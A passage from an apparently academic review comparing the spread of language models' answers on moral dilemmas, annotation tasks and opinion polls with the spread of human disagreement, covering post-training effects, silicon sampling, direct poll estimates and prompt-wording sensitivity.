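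*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models and people choose between patients who need a transplant, responds to this objection. It compares a model's answers with the human distribution because one system may make the same kind of decision many times, in which case its distribution of answers determines what happens to people overall. Taubenfeld and colleagues make a similar point about advice to millions of users, but they treat the comparison as a diagnosis and don't argue that an assistant should pick its advice at random to match the public.

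Their comparison across models avoids the objection because it compares ten models with ten people. They took one answer per scenario from each of ten models in different series, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Agreement across these models never fell below 83%, even where people were evenly divided. If each model had settled on a side independently of the others, agreement among ten answers would have averaged about 62%. The models therefore share many of their leanings. Using only one model per developer gave similar results.

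### The ban on hedging

The prompt limited each answer to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action. Taubenfeld and colleagues added these rules because most models otherwise tended to answer that both options were possible. The test therefore measures what models do when a user insists on a recommendation. A model could give a balanced answer to an ordinary request and still choose the same action in all 20 forced answers, so the 91% figure doesn't show that the model fails to detect the dilemma.

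The people in the study could say that the two actions were about equally good, and did so in 7% of votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues counted each of these as half a vote for each action. Leaving them out didn't change the main conclusions, so the difference in format explains little of the gap.

Other evidence suggests that a ban on hedging isn't the whole explanation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the models expressed no indecision in more than 75% of their responses to the kidney dilemmas where people did. They usually settled on a single recommendation.

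### Agreement on the wrong side

Low spread on a clear item is a good result only if the model takes the side that people agree on. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked this in scenarios where at least 80% of people preferred the same action. Small models often did little better than chance, and even some leading models chose the opposite action in 15–20% of cases.

One request came from someone who had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. For the manager with the frightened team, 90% of people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. The entropy of the answers alone would not have shown these differences, so a test of this kind should also report which side the model takes.

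### Dilemmas from an online forum

The same pattern appeared in real dilemmas. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The replies supplied 51,776 human judgments. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, an average of 32 times.

Models matched people well when at least 90% of the human replies agreed. When the human replies split about evenly, the share of "acceptable" judgments from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by 0.34 on average, which is roughly the difference between an 84–16 split and an even one. Drawing the answers from a panel of different models reduced the gap only to about 0.3. The models usually chose "acceptable".

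The human judgments were replies to the original posts, but the models judged versions that Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite in more general terms, to stop the models from recognising the posts. The rewriting may have removed some details that divided people, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits what Taubenfeld and colleagues found with scenarios that people and models read in the same form.

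Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those mentioned by models but only 35.2% of those mentioned by people. The difference in variety was largest in dilemmas that divided people. If people disagree because they weigh different values, a model that relies on the same few may be less likely to vary its judgments.

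A model may make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared people and models on 500 moral judgments. The models often matched the majority's verdict but differed from people in how much they appealed to considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises.

### Labelling political texts

Political scientists also use models to label texts, for instance to mark which speeches contain moral rhetoric. This task requires applying a written rule, but not deciding which side is right. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated the labelling from 14 published studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three doctoral students in political science labelled every text independently under the same instructions.

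Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time. They called a text clear if the other two students agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each model with the student they had set aside. In the seven studies where the students' labels were more reliable, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65.

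There were three students and only two possible labels, so every disagreement was a two-to-one split. The 0.66 means that the models matched the majority in about two-thirds of these cases. If two-thirds of all coders would choose the majority label, a fourth student would match it about as often.

The drop doesn't show that the models' own labels varied more on ambiguous texts. If two students label a text differently, a model will disagree with at least one of them even if it gives the same label in every run. Nakamura and colleagues therefore measured the models' variation directly, in three ways.

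They compared the 13 models with each other, ran seven open models with 64 versions of the instructions, and ran the same seven models ten times on identical instructions at temperature 1. For the comparisons across models and instructions, they used Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random will differ. With two possible labels, it runs from 0 to 0.5. For the repeated runs, they counted the texts whose label changed at least once. The table shows the overall result across models and the results for three of the seven open models.

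| What varied | Measure | Students agreed | Students divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (13 models) | Gini impurity | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Instructions, GPT-OSS 20B | Gini impurity | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Instructions, Gemma 3 27B | Gini impurity | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Instructions, Mistral 7B | Gini impurity | 0.186 | 0.173 |
| Repeated run, GPT-OSS 20B | Texts with a changed label | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Repeated run, Gemma 3 27B | Texts with a changed label | 0.9% | 2.0% |
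| Repeated run, Mistral 7B | Texts with a changed label | 11.9% | 15.0% |

The Gini figures come from the more reliable studies, and the figures for repeated runs come from all 14.

Disagreement across models was the most dependable sign of an ambiguous text. Changing the instructions also helped distinguish ambiguous texts from clear ones for six of the seven models, all except Mistral 7B, the oldest. Repeated runs did so clearly for only three: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Gemma 3 27B almost never changed its label between runs, even on texts that divided the students, but its labels varied more with the instructions on those texts. A researcher using only repeated sampling would have concluded that this model treated clear and ambiguous texts alike.

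Disagreement across models also predicted disagreement among experts. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues asked experts in the subject to label 20 texts, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% of the time on the second. The sample is small, but the experts' disagreement is hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge.

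Some of the ambiguity came from the labelling rules. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer rules for one study, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models' scores also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64. On a contested question, clearer wording would leave most of the disagreement in place.

### Scoring the politics of an argument

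*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) appears to show an even sharper contrast. The researchers had 22 models read 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and either score each one from 0 (left) to 100 (right) or mark it as having no political content. They then examined 1,000 arguments to see whether the models agreed on which were political. On the same kind of scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.578 on the 800 confident cases and −0.048 on the 200 ambiguous ones.

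However, they chose the ambiguous arguments because a group of 12 models had been evenly divided about them, so finding that models disagree on them is circular. If 22 models split 11–11 on every argument, the arithmetic alone would give a score of about −0.05.

Human disagreement is a better test, and by this measure the contrast between the confident and ambiguous cases nearly disappears. Three people judged each argument, and their agreement was 0.317 on the confident cases and 0.259 on the ambiguous ones. People found the whole task difficult, and the models' uncertainty only weakly predicted where people disagreed.

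People and models agreed more when the task was to compare arguments. Robinson and colleagues showed people pairs drawn from 100 clearly political arguments and asked which was further left or further right. They turned these judgments into a ranking and compared it with the rankings implied by the models' scores. Agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for individual models. On pairs where both people and models were confident, several models reached about 0.85. A model may therefore place arguments in much the same order as people, even when there is little agreement about whether a single argument is political.

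### When labelling fails to show disagreement

When models label text, their answers don't always vary more where people disagree more. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models which of 28 emotions each of 2,000 Reddit comments expressed. They collected 40 answers per comment and compared the entropy of those answers with the entropy of the human labels. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

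Each comment had only three to five human labels, so the human entropy was a rough estimate, which would weaken any correlation. But a much smaller model trained on human labels for this task reached a correlation of 0.47 with the same estimates, so the general-purpose models were missing some learnable information about human disagreement. The general-purpose models did best on emotions that have obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on emotions readers have to infer from context.

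A model may also have information about disagreement that sampling doesn't reveal. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of predicting how people would divide over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They either asked models directly what share of people would apply a label, or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. In 95% of 120 matched comparisons, the direct estimate was better at identifying which texts divided people.

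The wording of the sampling prompt helps explain this. If a model expects 60% of people to call a text hateful, the most likely label is "hateful" every time, so ten identical answers correctly follow the prompt. Pavlovic and Poesio found the opposite with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose sampled answers were closer to the human shares than its direct estimates. The better method may therefore depend on the model and the prompt.

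Ni and colleagues also tested models trained on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. On texts that divided people, these models came closer to the human split than comparable assistants in only 18% of comparisons. Asking them to reason for longer didn't help. Many current models are trained this way, which may make them more decisive on the questions where a decisive answer is least appropriate.

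One remedy is to train a model to report disagreement separately from its label. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. Their model learned to state lower confidence when the human labels were more evenly split, and it still predicted the majority label well. If a developer applied the method to political opinions, though, a stated confidence of 66% in favour of the death penalty would describe how popular that position is, and readers might mistake it for the strength of the case.

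### Why labelling and choosing might differ

Models seem to register ambiguity when they label texts but not when they choose a side, though the difference is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. On the texts that divided the students, the Gini impurity of 0.250 across 13 models corresponds to average agreement of between 75% and 85%. This is not far below the 83% or more that Taubenfeld and colleagues found across ten models in scenarios that divided people evenly. Under repeated sampling, four of the seven models that Nakamura and colleagues tested either gave nearly the same labels whether or not a text had divided the students, or varied about equally on both kinds of text.

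The studies also used different models, so part of the difference in their results may come from the models rather than the task. The labelling test with repeated runs covered only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, while the advice test included some of the largest commercial ones.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect more variation in labelling than in dilemmas. People often disagree about a label because the text is borderline or the rule is vague. The model is given the same text and rule, so a small change in the instructions can change its label. People disagree about a dilemma because they care about different things, and each may be quite sure of the answer. A model that has learned one set of priorities in post-training can be equally confident, and nothing in the dilemma would lead it to the other answer.

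This would also explain why different companies' models give the same advice. If their training rewards similar priorities, such as openness about feelings, they will tend to resolve the same dilemmas in the same way. Scherrer and colleagues' hypothesis about preference training is consistent with this explanation, but neither they nor Taubenfeld and colleagues compared a model before and after such training.

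The forced choice is a less convincing explanation, because Nakamura and colleagues also allowed only two labels and still found that disagreement across models rose on the ambiguous texts.

A researcher could test these explanations by asking the same model which action is better and, separately, how 100 people would divide, much as *Speak vs. Know* did with survey questions. The second question is needed because repeated recommendations look identical whether or not the model has information about the disagreement. If the model always recommends admitting to fear but estimates a 50–50 split among people, it has that information but its advice doesn't reflect it. If it estimates 95–5, its estimate of how people see the dilemma is wrong.

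### From everyday dilemmas to politics

Moral dilemmas and political questions are similar enough that the same design works for both, but the numerical results may differ. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) applied the design to political and social topics. GPT-4 sorted topics into controversial ones, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. The researchers then measured how much a model's answers changed between related questions on the same topic.

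Post-trained models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on them, while GPT-4o, which had the smallest gap, was about 17% more consistent. Versions without post-training were about equally consistent on every topic. This suggests that post-training can make a model's answers vary more on some controversial topics, even though it narrows the spread of answers to a single question.

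But a model that changes its answer between related questions isn't necessarily reflecting controversy. Someone may think euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it because patients might come under pressure. Moore and colleagues recognise this possibility. They also measured token probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly, and the models they tested are now old, so the study doesn't show whether a current model would change sides if asked the same question about euthanasia 20 times.

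Political questions differ from everyday dilemmas in ways that could shift the results in either direction. Companies often train models to avoid taking sides in politics, as the refusals on gun control in Triedman and Shmatikov's study suggest. A ban on hedging may therefore change a model's behaviour more on gun control than on whether to book a holiday. Political arguments are also much more familiar to models. The training data probably includes the standard cases for and against the death penalty many times, whereas the request about the trip to Iceland contains details that can decide the answer.

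A model's answers to a political questionnaire may not predict its advice either. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models to rate their agreement with the statements on which the scenarios were based. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in scenarios that divided people, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model that answers "undecided" to questions about taxes could similarly favour one side whenever someone asks it to choose between two budgets.

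The hardest part of a political version of the test is finding clear questions that are comparable to the contested ones. National parks and euthanasia differ in subject, emotional weight and how often people argue about them, so any of these could explain a difference in the spread of answers. Questions about executing murderers and executing shoplifters are a closer match. A researcher could also vary only the crime, from shoplifting through armed robbery to mass murder, and poll people on every version. If the model reflects public disagreement, its answers should vary most for the crimes that divide people most. If its answers switch from 20 against execution to 20 in favour between one crime and the next, it has a firm threshold, even where the public is split.

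## Comparisons with opinion polls

Polling people on every question in a test is expensive, so many researchers start from questions that pollsters have already asked. They ask a model each question with the same options the respondents saw, calculate the share of its answers that each option receives, and measure the distance between those shares and the poll's. They then average the distances over many questions. Most studies leave out respondents who refused to answer and rescale the remaining shares to add up to 100%.

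### OpinionQA

This line of research started with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from 15 Pew polls and published in 2023. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by reading the token probabilities of the option letters, then compared each model with US adults overall and with 60 groups, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over.

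Most of the questions have ordered options, so the comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to match the poll. Suppose 40% of poll respondents answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" has a distance of 1.0, because 30% of its answers would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the poll, with a distance of 0.8. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options and puts the first model closer, at 0.6 compared with 0.7 for the second.

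Santurkar and colleagues divided the distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, which gives these two models scores of 0.67 and 0.73. But a model that picked each of the four options equally often, whatever the question, would score 0.83. A model can therefore score fairly high just by spreading its answers across the options, even if they are unrelated to public opinion. A low score doesn't show whether the model favored an unpopular side or its answers varied too little.

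Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public in its opinions than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Post-trained models tended to match the public less well than earlier models without post-training, and OpenAI's post-trained models moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The model that put more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions also gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%.

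Santurkar and colleagues tested what this model was matching by sharpening each group's opinion distribution towards its most common answer. The model resembled the sharpened views of liberals and moderates more than their actual views. A researcher who compared only the most common answers would have found the model highly representative of Democrats, although it left out most of the disagreement among them.

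Other researchers soon adopted the method, which *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes as the de facto standard. That paper applied it to US census questions and used normalised entropy to measure spread separately from distance. Researchers have since found problems with token probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models to simulate a biased coin and found that the probabilities they assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the coin's bias. Several 2026 studies therefore collect written answers instead.

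### Three ways to obtain a distribution

Researchers can ask the death penalty question 20 times with no further context, which measures how the model answers by default. In silicon sampling, they describe a different respondent in each prompt, tell the model to answer as that person, and pool the answers. This measures how well the model imitates people. They can also ask the model what percentage of the public would choose each option, which measures how accurately it estimates public opinion.

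These procedures can give very different results for the same model and question. One variant, in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), uses a new paraphrase each time instead of repeating one prompt, which adds variation due to wording.

Pooling a model's answers across many personas can hide how little the answers vary within each persona. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 20 Pew questions as each of five personas, repeating each of the 100 combinations 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. Most of the spread in such a pooled distribution must come from differences between the personas.

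Suppose a model is asked to answer as a Republican half the time and as a Democrat the other half, and it always favours the death penalty as a Republican and always opposes it as a Democrat. Its pooled answers split 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and party accounts for all of it. In Pew's July 2026 figures, party would account for only about a tenth of the entropy if the parties were equally large, because Democrats are almost evenly divided among themselves. The model's pooled answers would look suitably divided, but the model would exaggerate how closely Americans' opinions on the death penalty follow party.

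Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of exaggeration in *Emulate or Estimate?*, where they had models answer Pew questions about the economy as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and upper-income people. Post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really were. Before post-training, the same models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size.

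A model's default answer isn't an average of the answers it gives when imitating different people. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) had models rate how harmful various claims would be as a man, as a woman, and from an average or neutral point of view. Ratings from that last point of view should lie between the men's and the women's. For Mistral-Large, no mix of its answers as men and as women could account for those ratings on any of the four divisive topics. The models tested are old, but the result is a reason not to substitute one procedure for another.

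### Whether uncertainty rises where people divide

A less demanding test is whether a model is more uncertain about questions that divide people more. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, using 38 Pew questions with no correct answer. They measured how divided people were by the entropy of the poll results and compared this with eight measures of uncertainty in small Llama and Mistral models. They counted a correlation of at least 0.3, in either direction, as meaningful.

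Entropy over the ten most probable next tokens tracked human division best overall, although the correlation was weaker in the larger models. The models' own ratings of their answers correlated with human division at below 0.3 in most cases. With only 38 questions, however, a correlation of 0.3 or stronger would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the study compared many combinations of model and measure.

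A follow-up study, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), used 2,998 questions from the Roper Center, an archive of US polls. Several entropy measures correlated at 0.5 or higher with human division in all ten models. They included entropy over the answer options, over the whole vocabulary, and over the 5 to 100 most probable tokens. The correlation for the probability of the most likely token did not consistently reach 0.3. That probability is the closest counterpart to within-model agreement, so the result favours entropy as the measure of how contested a question is.

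Part of the correlation may come from the number of options, which varied between questions and averaged 3.77. Questions with more options tend to have higher entropy for both people and models, whatever the subject. This could also help explain why entropy did better than the top probability, which depends less on how many options share the remaining probability. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would show whether the number of options contributes to the correlation.

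The models resembled people more in their uncertainty than in their opinions. The models' preferred answer matched the most popular human answer on 27% to 43% of questions, compared with 26.5% expected by chance. Their ranking of the options was about as far from the human ranking as a random order. A researcher could therefore use entropy to find questions that divide people, but not to predict which side most people take.

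A correlation also doesn't measure how large a model's uncertainty is. Suppose a model splits 99–1 on questions that divide people and 99.99–0.01 on questions that don't. Its entropy would correlate perfectly with human division, but 20 sampled answers to a divisive question would all be the same 82% of the time. Repeated sampling would mostly fail to reveal a distinction that is clear from the token probabilities. All the models in the follow-up had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many companies don't publish the token probabilities of larger models.

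### Loss of spread

When researchers use models to simulate a survey, the answers usually vary less than people's do. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this using World Values Survey data from 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, religion, general outlook and trust in others, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are as spread out as the real answers, and 0 means the predictions are all the same.

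Every model's answers were less spread out than people's, except those of Llama 3.1 70B before post-training. Ziaei followed that model through the stages of Tulu 3, a publicly documented post-training programme, and then trained it further on answers to other World Values Survey questions. The table gives the spread ratio separately for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and for Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

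| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After imitating example answers | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable problems | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| After further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

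The spread shrank most in the first stage, which trains the model to imitate example answers, with almost no gain in accuracy. The final stage made the predictions more accurate but reduced the spread further. In Nigeria, the final model kept only 11% of the spread.

One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The final model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the question was asked. GPT-4o's predictions had no spread on this question either. In Kenya, the real answers averaged 3.44. Yet the final model's predictions matched the answers of 79% of all respondents, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have considered this one of its best results.

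Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the final model's predictions and moved its overall spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51, as one would expect if the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1.

More spread isn't always better, though. Before post-training, the model's predictions varied more than people's answers did and were further from the right answer on average than after the first stage, so some of the extra spread was probably noise. The Wasserstein distance from the real distributions was 0.52 for this version and 0.55 for the final one, a difference too small to rank them with confidence. The distances were similar because the final model's predictions had less spread but were closer to the average opinion.

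A spread ratio is also easy to raise artificially. Ziaei replaced about 5% of the final model's predictions with those of a much smaller and less accurate model, and the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62. A ratio near 1 doesn't show that the model predicted unusual answers for the people who actually gave them.

### Post-training or the prediction task

Part of the loss could come from the task itself. If seven of the ten people who fit a description favour the death penalty, the best guess for each of them is "favour", so all ten guesses are the same. Any method that predicts the most likely answer for each person will lose the disagreement that the descriptions don't explain.

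Ziaei estimated how large this effect should be. The descriptions explained only about a tenth of the variance in people's answers, so a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would keep about 31% of the standard deviation (roughly the square root of a tenth). The final model kept well over 31% in the Western countries but less than that in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. In those three countries it had lost even variation that the descriptions could have predicted, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the loss.

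*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the task itself is one cause of the reduced spread. The researchers gave three language models a person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and some basic facts about them, and asked the models to predict the person's answers to 14 other questions. They gave the same information to a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees and uses no language model. The random forest's spread ratio was 0.72, while the language models' ratios were 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85. A simpler statistical model that used only the basic facts had a ratio of 0.38, which is consistent with less information leading to less varied guesses.

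The comparison somewhat favored the language models, because their prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question, which may have made their predictions more varied. Still, the random forest, which had no post-training, lost more spread than two of the three language models.

Ku and colleagues also tested the language models after removing the internal pattern that triggers refusals. The spread ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for one model but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for the other two. Safety training therefore had no consistent effect on spread. But this technique leaves the rest of post-training in place, including the imitation of example answers, which coincided with the largest loss in Ziaei's study.

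Experiments without survey respondents make a stronger case against post-training. Jang and colleagues told models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, so the models didn't have to predict anything about people. With those probabilities, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 attempts. For the OLMo 2 family of models, the average total variation distance from the stated probabilities was 0.24 before post-training and rose at each stage, to 0.44.

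Jang and colleagues then varied the amount of post-training directly. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after post-training, and added back a quarter of it, half of it, and so on. The more they added, the further the model's choices were from the stated probabilities. Training a related model further on computer code, without example conversations, did not have this effect.

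*The One-Word Census* (2026) also found the largest change at the first stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The test used 96 prompts that each called for a one-word answer. After this stage, the share of one model's answers that matched the most common answer among 105 other models rose from 23% to 54%, and its answers became less varied. Some of that shift came from the model learning to answer the question at all. Later stages changed little. The models tested already tended to rank the common answer first before post-training, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

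The two causes probably work together. The limited information in a description determines how much variation in answers would be lost if a model gave only its best guess, and post-training appears to push models closer to doing that every time. When a researcher repeats one prompt with no description, post-training is the more likely cause of a missing minority answer, because a model trained only to predict text should give each answer about as often as it predicts that answer would appear.

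Attempts to improve a model's predictions of individual answers can worsen its match to the overall distribution of answers. Ziaei tried to restore the spread of a model's answers by rewarding each answer according to how common it was among people in the same country. Always giving the most common answer brought the highest reward, and the model's spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) describes the same conflict, which can arise without any training.

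### Estimating a poll directly

A model that always takes the same side may still be able to estimate how divided people are. Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested this in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), using 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they asked GPT-4o-mini 20 times to answer as a member of the group, and separately asked it to estimate how the group's answers were distributed.

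The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The 20 repeated answers were often identical, so their standard deviation was zero even for groups that were divided. They did better only in some cases where the group was nearly unanimous. The direct estimates were slightly too spread out on average, but their spread varied from question to question in much the same way as that of the real answers. This variation helps distinguish them from the output of a model that predicts disagreement on every question.

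Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, using 59 four-option Pew questions. For the simulated respondents, they collected free-text answers and had another model match each one to an option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the poll, so lower figures mean a closer match.

| Model | Simulated respondents | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
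| Qwen3 14B, before post-training | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, after | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, before | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, after | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 0.142 |
| Even split among the options | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made all three models worse at simulating respondents but two of them better at estimating the poll results. The contrast was clearest in the larger Olmo model. After post-training, its simulated respondents were further from public opinion than an even split would have been, while its estimate was much closer.

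The models without post-training were not especially good at simulating people either. They did about as well as an even split across the answer options by this measure, although they clearly beat it on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option. Companies don't release their leading models without post-training, so outsiders can't check whether the same contrast holds for those models.

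Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a survey respondent, which limits the variety of its answers. Estimating a poll result fits the assistant role because it means answering an ordinary factual question. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training lowers the entropy of all the model's output. Either would explain why poll estimates are less affected than simulated responses, since the model can state a 60–40 split in a single confident answer.

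A model can correctly estimate that opinion is divided and still give the same answer every time. A study found this pattern when it compared the answers models gave as typical members of a country with their estimates of opinion there. An entropy of zero over 20 answers is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks information about a controversy.

GPT-4o-mini may have memorized some of the published survey figures, because its training data ran to October 2023, seven months after the results came out. Its estimates of average opinion were also less accurate for strongly conservative groups. A model can also overestimate disagreement. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state a distribution for each respondent and drew an answer from it, the spread of answers to the question about wife-beating rose from zero to almost exactly the human level. But the same method raised the spread to twice the human level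 on whether family is important in life, where nearly everyone agrees.

### The objection that a model is not a population

Like the tests on moral dilemmas, poll comparisons compare one model with many people. It isn't obvious why a model's answers should divide 66–32 when nobody expects a single abolitionist's answers to do so. Moore, Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on treating a group's disagreement as comparable to one model's uncertainty.

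The objection doesn't apply to silicon sampling, in which a researcher uses the model in place of survey respondents. The model is then meant to reproduce the population's opinions, so a simulation of Nigerian respondents has failed if its answers show a ninth of the real spread. The objection still applies to tests of how an assistant answers its users.

A second reply is that a model isn't one person either, especially before post-training. Comparing it with a poll before and after post-training can therefore show what that training changed, which is useful to know even if models don't need to match the public. OpenAI's post-trained models, for example, moved towards the views of groups that resembled the workers OpenAI had hired to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated.

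Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and advise developers not to treat it as a score to maximise. A model that matched the public exactly would express racist views as often as the public does, and no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. The choice of population matters even more across countries, since a model can't match public opinion in both Kenya and the Netherlands unless the prompt identifies the country.

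A less demanding test checks only whether the model's uncertainty rises with public division. The model can take any side and need not match the poll's percentages. But this test still assumes that controversy should make the model less sure. A committed opponent of the death penalty may be as certain about it as about shoplifting, and may have good arguments for that certainty.

Asking directly for an estimate of public opinion avoids the objection. How Americans divide on the death penalty is a factual question that one person can answer, and an informed abolitionist will report that most people in Pew's survey disagree with them. Similarly, a model can oppose the death penalty in all 20 samples and still estimate public opinion accurately. A badly wrong estimate would be much stronger evidence than the repeated answers that the model fails to reflect the controversy.

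A user who asks whether the state should keep the death penalty normally gets the model's own answer, not its estimate of how the public would respond to a poll. Poll results alone can't determine whether that answer should reflect public disagreement. A simulated survey of Kenya should include some respondents who say that wife-beating can be justified, but an assistant that gave this answer to the same share of its Kenyan users would do harm.

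## Effects of wording, answer format and option order

A model's answers often change substantially when the questions are asked in another reasonable way, but comparing a model with a poll assumes they would stay much the same. A questionnaire can create spread in the answers, for example by combining wordings that push the model towards opposite sides, or hide it, for example by offering no way to answer "undecided".

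According to a summary in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models take different positions in forced-choice tests than when they can answer freely. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk et al., 2024) proposed tests of whether a model's left-liberal leaning persists when the prompt changes, using statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven EU countries.

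### Paraphrases

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that standard sampling settings had a minimal effect on models' scores, while prompt phrasing and further training both changed them significantly. Further training on politically neutral text shifted the scores no differently from training on political text.

This result may be partly due to the test combining answers to 62 statements. Random variation in single answers largely cancels out, but a new instruction such as "state your opinion" can push many answers in the same direction. The result therefore doesn't show that temperature has little effect on the entropy of answers to a single statement.

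How much wording matters also depends on what counts as a changed answer. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 World Values Survey questions to models with eight different prompts, and 56.3% of the questions received inconsistent answers. But on 95.5% of them, more than half the answers fell on one option or its immediate neighbours. Many of the inconsistencies were probably differences of degree, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", rather than changes of side.

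In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes, and worded each direct question in three ways. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, at least one wording produced the opposite stance. This happened with eight of the nine models on Kashmir.

However, they collected only one answer per wording, at a temperature of 0.9. If a model's answers split 80–20 on an issue under every wording, three answers, one from each wording, would still disagree 48% of the time by chance. Some of the 42 changes may therefore be sampling noise, and we can't tell from this design how many.

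### Reversed questions

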